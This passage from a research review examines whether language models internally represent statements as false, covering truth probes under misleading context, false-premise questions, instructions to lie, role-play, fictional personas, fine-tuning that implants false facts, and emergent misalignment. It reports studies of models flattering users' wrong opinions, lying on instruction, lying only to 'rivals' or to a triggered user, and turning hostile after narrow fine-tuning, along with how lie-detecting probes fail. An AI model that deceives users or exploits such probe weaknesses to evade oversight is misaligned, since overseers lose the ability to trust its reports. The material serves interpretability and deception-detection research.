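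Some of this accuracy may come from how the passages are made. A common way to make a contradictory passage is to swap one name for another, and a passage about Poland that keeps mentioning London may look odd even to a model that hasn't stored Poland's capital. Detecting a conflict is also not quite the same as detecting falsity, because either the context or the model's stored knowledge may be wrong. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. A model trained before the 2026 final has stored Argentina as the champion, so a prompt that correctly reports Spain's victory contradicts the model's stored knowledge, as a false report would.

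Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned several models on prompts that contained a false statement ("Paris is in England"), a question ("Where is Paris?") and an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it. In each model they found a single direction in one layer that switched the answer between "England", from the context, and "France", from the model's prior knowledge. The same direction also worked in the base models, which were trained only on prediction, and without any instruction in the prompt. Prediction training alone therefore seems to produce a setting for how much a model relies on the context. That setting could explain much of the behavior that people attribute to a falsity signal, because a model with both answers available can select one without marking the other as false.

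When a false statement in the prompt conflicts with a fact the model has memorized, which one the model follows is erratic. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on such conflicts and found that larger ones generally relied more on memory. But rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the falsehood from 29% to 93%, while in several other models the same paragraph lowered it. True statements about other countries' capitals made the Pythia models less likely to follow the falsehood, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts. But descriptions of the country in question, with its capital removed, had the same effect, so the extra text may only have helped the models retrieve the stored fact.

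In every model family tested, the logit lens separated the two answers clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the results from the wrongly labelled examples, but it doesn't mean that the model favours the right answer until a late layer reverses that preference. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions prefaced by a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"), and seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for the user's answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19. The right answer had no strong lead at any earlier layer, although it gained one when the prompt contained no opinion. The opinion therefore appears to stop the right answer from forming, rather than override it as the title suggests.

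To support the word "overridden", Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one layer of Llama with the state from a prompt without the opinion. Llama then agreed with the user much less. However, they replaced it at layer 32, the model's last, whose hidden state determines the output, so the result provides little evidence about how the preference arose.

A model that adopts a false claim may also be treating it as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four frontier models by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. The models adopted it more often from an expert or a reference work than from the user, and more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. A predictor that tracks the reliability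 of its sources would behave this way without any signal that the claim is false. Smaller models may be less sensitive to who makes a claim. Those that Wang and colleagues tested were about equally likely to agree with a self-described beginner and a self-described expert.

Shapira and colleagues then set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to a user in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models gave in less often, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right. They still learned arbitrary labels from examples as well as before. So copying labels and adopting claims depend at least partly on different weights, and Halawi's heads probably don't explain why a model accepts that London is the capital of Poland.

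*Believe It or Not* (2025) applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to false claims that the prompt had presented as fact. The probes classified those claims as closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. This is compatible with Zhao's conflict signal, since a hidden state can encode both that a passage contradicts the model's memory and that its claim holds for present purposes. But it makes a model's correct answer without the context weaker evidence that the model represents the context as false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same objection to tests of deception, many of which measure what a model believes in one prompt and assume that it believes the same thing in another.

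### Questions that rest on a false premise

A question can assume something false without stating it. "Why did Einstein win the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics?" assumes that he won the 1920 prize, but he won the 1921 prize. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Particular words and constructions trigger presuppositions, including verbs such as "realise" and definite descriptions such as "the king of France" (*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, 2025).

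Models often go along with false premises even when they have stored the relevant fact. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, collected facts about films that Llama 2 13B could state when asked directly, then built questions containing false versions of those facts. The model's accuracy was 24.3% on these questions, compared with 100% on the direct ones. The 100% follows from how the facts were selected, but that selection also means ignorance can't explain the drop.

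To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues replaced the false detail with a meaningless placeholder, recorded what each attention head did, and put those recordings back into the original run one head at a time. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, interfered with recall of the true fact when the false detail was present. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. These heads bring the false detail into the computation, so their effect isn't evidence that the model has recognised it as false. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model was more uncertain when it went wrong, with an AUC above 0.9 for the 13-billion-parameter version. But their best measure of uncertainty sorts the model's sampled answers into right and wrong before computing a score, so part of the correlation between uncertainty and error is built in.

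Questions made from templates are easy to study but unlike the ones people ask. *CREPE* (2022) collected real questions from an online forum and labelled those with false presuppositions, about a quarter of the total. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 of the CREPE questions, half of which had a false premise. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is what guessing would score.

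| Way of detecting a false premise | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Linear probe trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Direction between the average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The models therefore carry a moderate internal signal. On SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, similar probes scored 0.97 or more, but a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87, so most of the probes' apparent success came from vocabulary. It is also unclear whether the signal on the forum questions is specific to falsehood. A probe trained on SelfAware, where many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the false premises, so both probes may partly detect that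 a question has no straightforward answer.

By default, the signal has no visible effect on the reply. When Wagner asked Llama 3.1 8B questions with 120 false premises, it explicitly objected to none of them. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones, and in one case denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them. A model that checks premises poorly therefore also objects to ordinary questions, a problem reflected in the full title of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

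Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions to give the instruction to check. Llama's rate of objection fell to 42% for false premises and 14% for sound ones. The hidden states therefore contained information that would have improved the model's replies, but the model made little use of it until an outside program acted on it. Detecting that a premise is false is still easier than stating what is wrong with it. When every question included the instruction, an automatic check confirmed that Llama objected correctly to 47% of the false premises and Qwen to 61%.

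Wagner did not alter the signal inside the models, so the study can't show what strengthening it would do. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) altered a related feature in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They found a direction that separates questions that can be answered from a given passage from those that can't. Adding it made two models decline 97% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95% of the answerable ones. They had selected the direction for how well it made the model output "unanswerable", so it may mainly control whether the model declines, rather than represent what is wrong with the question. It also transferred poorly to the forum questions, with F1 scores of 59% to 62% even after the threshold was adjusted.

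Using a signal of error to correct an answer is harder still. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, with up to 7 billion parameters, along the direction that a probe used to detect made-up answers. No wrong answer became right at any of the six steering strengths tested. The direction may be a by-product that later layers don't use, or steering at one layer and one token may be too crude. Ravfogel and colleagues had more success steering Llama 3 8B at every token, but they measured only a shift in probability, which is much easier to achieve than a corrected answer.

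## Whether the truth direction survives instructions to lie, role-play and fiction

Suppose a user tells a model to lie and then asks whether Tokyo is in Japan. Many models will answer "no", but it is less clear how a truth probe would classify "Tokyo is in Japan" from the model's activations. If the model keeps its stored facts separate from its representation of the source, here a liar, the probe should still classify the statement as true, because only the speaker has changed. Its AUC should then be near 1. If the probe detects only which answer fits the context, it should classify the statement as false, and its AUC should be near 0.

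This test works only if the probe stays fixed. A probe retrained on the lying model's hidden states, with the true answers as labels, can succeed on either view, because a reversed direction still separates true statements from false ones.

### Orders to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had seven models label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant that must assess the statement correctly, and the deceptive prompt described a dishonest one that must assess it incorrectly. The neutral prompt mentioned neither honesty nor correctness, and gave almost the same accuracy as the truthful one on simple statements. The table shows how often the models labelled those simple statements correctly.

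| Model | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Long and colleagues conclude that all of these models readily follow deceptive instructions, but Mistral hardly lied at all. A model would also score about 50% by giving the same answer every time. Only the first two models lied reliably, and the researchers examined the hidden states of only those two.

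Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer the model was supposed to give, using the hidden state just before it answered. At the best layers, the probes for Llama were about 84% accurate under the truthful prompt and 80% under the deceptive one. For Gemma, the figures were 86% and 87%. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers only change which word the model outputs. The result doesn't show this, because the required answer under the deceptive prompt is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its labels swapped. The probes could therefore be accurate whether or not the factual signal survives. Distinguishing these possibilities would require training a probe under the truthful prompt and testing it under the deceptive one.

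The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from many thousands. The average features under the truthful and neutral prompts were nearly the same. Under the deceptive prompt they diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, and the distance peaked at layer 16 (layer 21 in Gemma). Some features were active mainly under one prompt. One at layer 16 of Llama was active almost exclusively under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the deceptive prompt.

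These averages, however, combine true and false statements, so they show the effect of the prompt but not how the representation of truth changes. Words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" would presumably activate different features whatever statement followed. The switches are therefore better evidence that the model represents the source than that it represents falsity.

### The fact first, then the lie

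Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed one truth direction for Llama 3.1 8B under an honest prompt and another under a prompt to lie, then measured the angle between them at each layer. At the layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. They began to diverge at around layer 9, became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The same pattern appeared with many of the 156 wordings they tried for the instruction to lie. It also appeared when they told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when they gave it a role, such as a salesperson on commission, without telling it to lie.

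Yang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. If so, a truth probe should classify statements correctly in the earlier layers and reverse its labels in the later ones. Some reversal near the output is unavoidable, because when the model is told to lie, the last hidden state before the answer must produce "False" for a true statement. The agreement in the earlier layers is more informative, because a probe that registered only the answer that suits the instruction would not produce it.

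The turning isn't specific to falsehood. The researchers also found it when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. They did not find it for questions that the model reliably got wrong on its own. For those questions, true and false statements were harder to separate and there was no stable direction to turn, so a deliberate lie looks quite different from ignorance inside this model.

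Copying the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones pushed the model's answers towards lies and also changed its truth direction. Copying the same number of random heads did almost nothing. The heads therefore influence both the answers and the direction, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in direction causes the lies. The model sometimes told the truth despite the instruction to lie. In those cases, its hidden states still resembled those from lying runs along the direction that separated honest from lying runs, so they carried information about the assigned role that could not be read from the answer. That information could be little more than a trace of the instruction.

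Retraining a probe for each prompt can also make the truth direction appear to flip. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals but not allies. A probe retrained for each version, on truthful trials with allies, had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on trials with rivals. A single probe, trained under one reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The retrained probe's low scores therefore don't by themselves show that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. On one version, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, so only one of the two directions in the same hidden states had reversed.

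In that game, the prompt states the fact that the model has to report or hide, so the surviving direction might only detect a copy of the prompt. A harder version makes this less likely, because Gemma 2 9B had to work out the fact by comparing two quantities under a rule. A probe for that fact performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly by layer 24, whereas a probe could read a stated fact by layer 4.

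Context can shift a statement's position along a truth direction even without an instruction to lie. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports this effect in four models, even when the context was irrelevant to the statement. In another experiment, moving a premise along such a direction partly determined the positions of related statements. The second result gives more direct evidence than a probe can that the model uses the direction, because it suggests that the position of earlier text affects how the model evaluates later text.

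Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that a passage contradicting a model's stored knowledge turned what they call its truth vector more than a passage that agreed with it. For each statement, they took the model's hidden state when it was about to argue for the true side and subtracted its hidden state when it was about to argue for the false side. They then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without a passage. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, regardless of which side is true.

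### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues followed a truth direction through whole conversations. They gave Gemma 3 27B simple science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied the answer "Yes" once and "No" once for each. "Yes" was the right answer to half of the questions. They trained a linear probe to separate right from wrong answers using the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". The model had already received the answer at that point, so the probe classified the supplied answers, including ones the model would not have given.

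They summarised the results with a margin score:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the right and wrong answers to question $i$. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative total means the probe tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

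With no earlier conversation, the margin on questions held out from training was clearly positive. It fell sharply once the user announced opposite day and turned negative after two sample answers. A direction fitted to questions about ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that they hadn't found a truth direction. In an ordinary conversation, as in the trials with allies, the right answer is also the one the model should give, so their probe could have learned to detect either property.

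They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the questions in its training set, labelled by factual correctness. The new direction separated right answers from wrong ones whether or not it was opposite day. So the first probe had flipped even though the truth was still readable from the hidden states, as it was in the game with allies and rivals.

### Conversations that change the answer

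The sturdier probe then faced two long conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user discusses consciousness with a language model. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither. The researchers replayed the scripts as though it had, then asked their questions. The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed as follows:

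| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe showed the same split. Its margin for general facts stayed roughly constant, while its margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, even though the probe had been resistant to opposite day. Gemma's own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness had a similar effect, so the result didn't depend on using replies written by another model.

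Lampinen and colleagues also found no sign of the two stages that Yang and colleagues reported. The topic questions had already reversed by the first layers where the probe could reliably detect truth, about a third of the way through the network. The comparison is imperfect, because Lampinen and colleagues took their hidden states after the answer, when the model had already processed the whole question. But a late change of output is unlikely to explain a reversal this early in the network.

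In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that it has been an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved substantially back towards the right answers, though it stayed below zero. Oddly, the margin for general facts shrank, though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

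Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it follows a long conversation less well. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but the researchers couldn't test it on the conversations because it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance before the conversations began.

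### Stories and characters

A story can contain as many falsehoods as a conversation without the model asserting them. Lampinen and colleagues wrote two exchanges in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin for related questions. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares its name with the model reading it changed the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So false content alone doesn't reverse the direction. The researchers suggest that models adapt more when a conversation implies that they have played a role than when the pretence is explicit.

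The result also has a simpler explanation. A user who asks a new question about the Sun after reading a story about people living in it probably still wants a real answer, so the true answer is also the one that fits the context. A probe that detected only which answer fits would have given the same result, so the experiment can't show whether the probe detects truth or fit. Putting the question to a character inside the story would be a better test.

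A truth direction can cover statements that are true only within a fiction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The probes must therefore respond partly to whether a statement is true in the world it is about, since Frodo does not exist in the real one.

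The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the user had asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as the lies in this test, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked only truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked only what the user wanted should have scored near 1. The score suggests that the probes tracked some of both. A probe trained on every kind of material scored well on all of them, which the researchers present as evidence of a general truth direction. Given their labels, though, it must classify true statements as honest in ordinary contexts and false ones as honest in this one, so it detects whether a statement suits the context.

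In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They collected each model's answers about the same facts, both in character and as the ordinary assistant. They placed both answers after the same persona instruction so that a probe couldn't identify the false one from the instruction alone.

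| Probe trained on | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| The same, plus forced opposite answers | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The researchers also force the model to give the opposite answer, much like opposite day. For example, they tell it to answer "No" to everything, ask whether oxygen has the symbol O, and label "Yes" as the true answer. On Gemma 4, adding such examples to the training data turned a probe that ranked false answers above true ones into a nearly perfect one.

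Another test suggests why. The researchers asked for answers to simple sums in a particular kind of bracket, then compared a right answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the requested ones. On Llama, the probe without forced answers scored 0.105, so it usually ranked the wrong answer in the requested brackets higher. It had learned to detect something closer to whether an answer followed the instructions than whether it was true.

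Fiction was the hardest case even for the better probe. In all three models, the persona with the lowest score was fictional, and the wizard's score on Gemma 3 was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training text describes fictional worlds so fully that their facts mix with facts about the real world. The results for Frodo fit this explanation, since a probe that responds to truth within a story will tend to classify a wizard's claims about winged horses as true.

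### What a flip can mean

A probe might flip during a conversation because the model can no longer retrieve the relevant facts, even though they remain stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. The preserved general facts rule out a wholesale failure of retrieval, but not one limited to facts about chakras. The argument between two copies is better evidence, because if the margin returns whenever the model changes sides, the information behind it must have remained available.

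Another possibility is that the conversation has persuaded the model of the false claims. This fits the general facts, because someone can change their mind about chakras without forgetting how sound travels. It fits the argument poorly, because something that reverses with every change of speaker is hardly a belief. The weak effect of stories doesn't help to test this explanation, because readers aren't expected to believe a story.

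A flip could also mean that the probe tracks the viewpoint of the character whose words come next. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account, based on the view of language models as role-players. It explains why the direction flips in the argument but not for general facts, since someone who believes in chakras can still hold ordinary beliefs about vacuums. An ideal predictor would also have to track this viewpoint. But the direction would then represent what the character believes, without marking the context as false. Another direction might mark it as false, although nothing in these conversations requires one to.

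Finally, the first opposite-day probe did not measure truth, and the second may not have either. Someone who plays opposite day knows the right answers and says the reverse. In both kinds of training example, therefore, the right answer was also what the speaker believed, and a probe could have learned to detect the speaker's beliefs instead. Truth and belief differ only when the speaker is sincerely wrong, as in the chakra conversation, where the probe flipped.

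In one of von Klinski's tests, the researchers told the model that it was playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. On Gemma 3, the probe trained without forced answers scored 0.000, meaning it always ranked Nora's belief above the truth. The probe trained with forced answers scored 0.999. Training a probe against obedience was therefore enough to stop it from following a belief stated in a single line, even though no training example contained a mistaken speaker.

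That makes the chakra result harder to explain, because both studies used Gemma 3 27B and trained their probes on reversed answers. Von Klinski and colleagues used single instructions rather than long conversations, and took the hidden state at the end of the reply rather than at "Yes" or "No". They also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly every time, whereas Gemma got more than a fifth of the chakra questions wrong before the conversation began. Any of these differences could matter. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also found that prompting models to adopt historical personas left truth probe readings largely unchanged, which again suggests that a long conversation affects the readings in a way that a short instruction doesn't. Applying von Klinski's probe to the chakra script would be a simple way to test this.

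The evidence from conversations is also thin. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few, and acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The right answer to a question about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?", is debatable, which is partly why they added the chakra script. Most importantly, they did not show that the states they probed cause anything, because those states come after the answer.

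They did steer the model before it answered, along a separate direction that predicted whether the right answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, this steering made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with or without an earlier conversation. The effect of steering along a direction can therefore depend on the context, though it doesn't always.

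A truth direction that survives may also have little influence on the answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found two directions in a Gemma 2 model instructed to deceive rivals. One tracked the truth with both allies and rivals, and the other flipped with rivals. On trials with rivals where the true value was 1, steering along the first direction moved the share of truthful answers only between about 37% and 52%, while steering along the second moved it between 16% and 93%. The model's answer seems to depend more on the direction that flips, although steering every trial the same way could simply have made one of the two answers more likely.

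## What changes when training itself rewards false statements

In the experiments on lying, role-play and fiction, the falsehood was always in the prompt, so the model still had its stored facts. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, may alter those facts if the examples are false, because the loss rewards the model for matching them.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of examples that name Rome as the capital of France. Any of three changes would lower its loss. The model might keep its association between France and Paris but learn to output "Rome" anyway. It might replace that association and store Rome as the capital. Or it might learn to produce "Rome" after certain words without retrieving any fact about France. A model that keeps the original fact could still register a mismatch whenever it writes "Rome", but one that has replaced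 the fact could not, because the sentence agrees with what it has stored.

We can't distinguish these changes by asking direct questions, because the model answers "Rome" in every case. Indirect questions can reveal a replaced fact. If someone asks how long it takes to fly from London to the French capital, a model that has replaced the fact will give the time to Rome. A kept fact is harder to distinguish from an output habit, because the indirect answers stay the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we need evidence about whether the model retrieves "Paris" when it writes "Rome".

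In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a similar case, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think the model is probably reacting to a trigger rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. They add that such a model may represent its answers as false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

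Some fine-tuned models seem to retain the right answer even when they give a false one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes experiments from 2024 on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others. In the untruthful contexts, probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the untruthful output. But these models still needed the right answers for the truthful contexts, and a model trained only on the false version would not have that reason to retain the true one.

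### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, tested how completely fine-tuning can replace a fact. They chose 24 falsehoods, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. For each falsehood, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbooks. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. For comparison, they tried a persuasive prompt that asserted the falsehood, and directly editing particular associations in the weights.

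Except on the most blatant falsehoods, the fine-tuned models usually applied the false claims they had learned to tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted models did too, but the edited ones mostly did not. The researchers also told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue with it over four turns. Under this pressure, the prompted models often gave up the false claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it.

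The variety of the documents mattered as much as their content. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many kinds of document, but were much less likely to apply the false fact to related questions. Repetition alone may therefore produce something close to a habit of stating the claim, while varied documents lead the model to connect it with the rest of what it has learned.

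It made little difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Even if a model can distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, doing so would not have helped it predict these documents, because all the documents about a claim agreed with each other.

Training did not always remove the old fact. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Another fine-tuned model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. It had kept the true answer as common advice but no longer treated it as correct.

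Slocum and colleagues then applied ordinary truth probes to the altered models. The probes usually classified the false version as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. They did the same for the prompted models, even though those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A reversed probe reading is therefore weak evidence that training has replaced a fact. Training on a claim also makes its wording more probable, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many truth probes are sensitive to how likely a response is.

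In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from things the model had learned normally. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes on these facts and 20 others that they had not altered. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training data. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about conceivable earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. In these cases the model had little or nothing stored that contradicted the claim, so a signal based on comparing statements with stored facts would miss them too.

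The probes' success on the other falsehoods doesn't prove that the model represented them as false. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The researchers included true implanted facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising invented documents, but true and false documents may still differ in style.

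### Personas and emergent misalignment

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied false claims that a character would believe, using 15 personas that included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared 120 false claims that the persona would have endorsed, such as that an ether carries light, with 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since all the claims are false, a difference between the two sets reflects the persona's opinions rather than whether the claims are true.

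The lightest way to induce a persona was a prompt describing the character. Another was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the context, without naming the character. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive method, open character training, started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It first trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own usual answers, then trained it to describe itself in character.

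For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad output begins to behave badly on unrelated topics. Their models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The one based on Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful or hostile answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning.

To measure changes inside the models, the researchers rescaled the output of a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved falsehoods up this scale. Because fine-tuning can turn the truth direction, they retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model on ordinary true and false statements. They also tested behaviour by inserting a false claim as the model's own reply and having the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, the user asked a question whose answer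 depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on a persona changed what the model said much more than how it represented the claims. The model gave the character's identity in 98.4% of its answers to questions about who it was, but usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged. In one exchange it asserted, as Darwin, that an ether carries light, then stayed in character when the user challenged it and said that the question was beyond Darwin's competence. Models fine-tuned on personas defended 64.9% of the true claims that people of the period accepted and 0.5% of the falsehoods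 that the persona would have rejected.

We would expect this of a model that has kept its facts and learned to speak as someone else. But the training may have contained few of the false claims. Every persona answered the same 300 questions, from "Who are you?" to one about a smell that brings back memories. Questions that suit both Thucydides and Alan Turing would rarely call for a particular scientific error. The small change in the probe score may therefore show only that learning a character's manner doesn't replace facts that rarely came up in training.

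Open character training probably had a larger effect than its probe score of 0.124 suggests. That score is the rise for claims the persona would endorse minus the rise for claims it would reject, measured at layer 30. The researchers found that a probe at that layer did no better than chance on statements in a chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked and where they measured the misaligned model, the difference was 0.201, compared with −0.029 for ordinary persona fine-tuning. Open character training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Of the persona methods, it comes closest to changing which answers the model treats as right.

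Emergent misalignment raised both the probe scores and the rate at which models defended false claims, but not for the same statements. The 0.28 rise in probe score is an average for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Many of the claims that praise these people, such as that Stalin was a great leader, are as much about values as about facts. For ordinary factual errors, the probe score rose by only 0.01. The 56% defense rate in the table covers 13 kinds of falsehood, and the model often defended ordinary factual errors too. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge test therefore measures a general reluctance to back down. But such a reluctance doesn't easily explain why the misaligned model defended only 35% of true statements, a lower rate than for false ones.

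The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between personas and emergent misalignment. With 7,049 examples each, a Llama model trained to answer as Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of its false claims, and one trained on bad medical advice defended 45.8%. The difference also doesn't depend entirely on training the model to assert falsehoods. After a Qwen model was fine-tuned on insecure code, which contains no claims about history, its probe score for denials of atrocities rose by 0.23.

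*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that misalignment may depend on whether the model retains the true fact its training contradicts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 27B on one false fact at a time. They generated the training examples with an instruction to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, then removed the instruction before training. After training, they measured how much higher a truth probe still ranked the true version than the false one. The larger this gap was, the more misaligned the model became, with no clear loss of knowledge.

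One explanation is that a model which still represents the truth learns from such examples to write like a source that says false things, and then does so on other topics. If training has changed what the model represents as true, the examples only teach it a new fact. But the result is a correlation across facts, and the facts that a model still represents as true after training may be those whose denial is especially blatant. Blatant denials might cause misalignment for some other reason. The result is compatible with the higher probe scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found, because those scores rose most for claims about atrocities and hardly at all for ordinary facts.

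### Why a false answer does not reveal a belief

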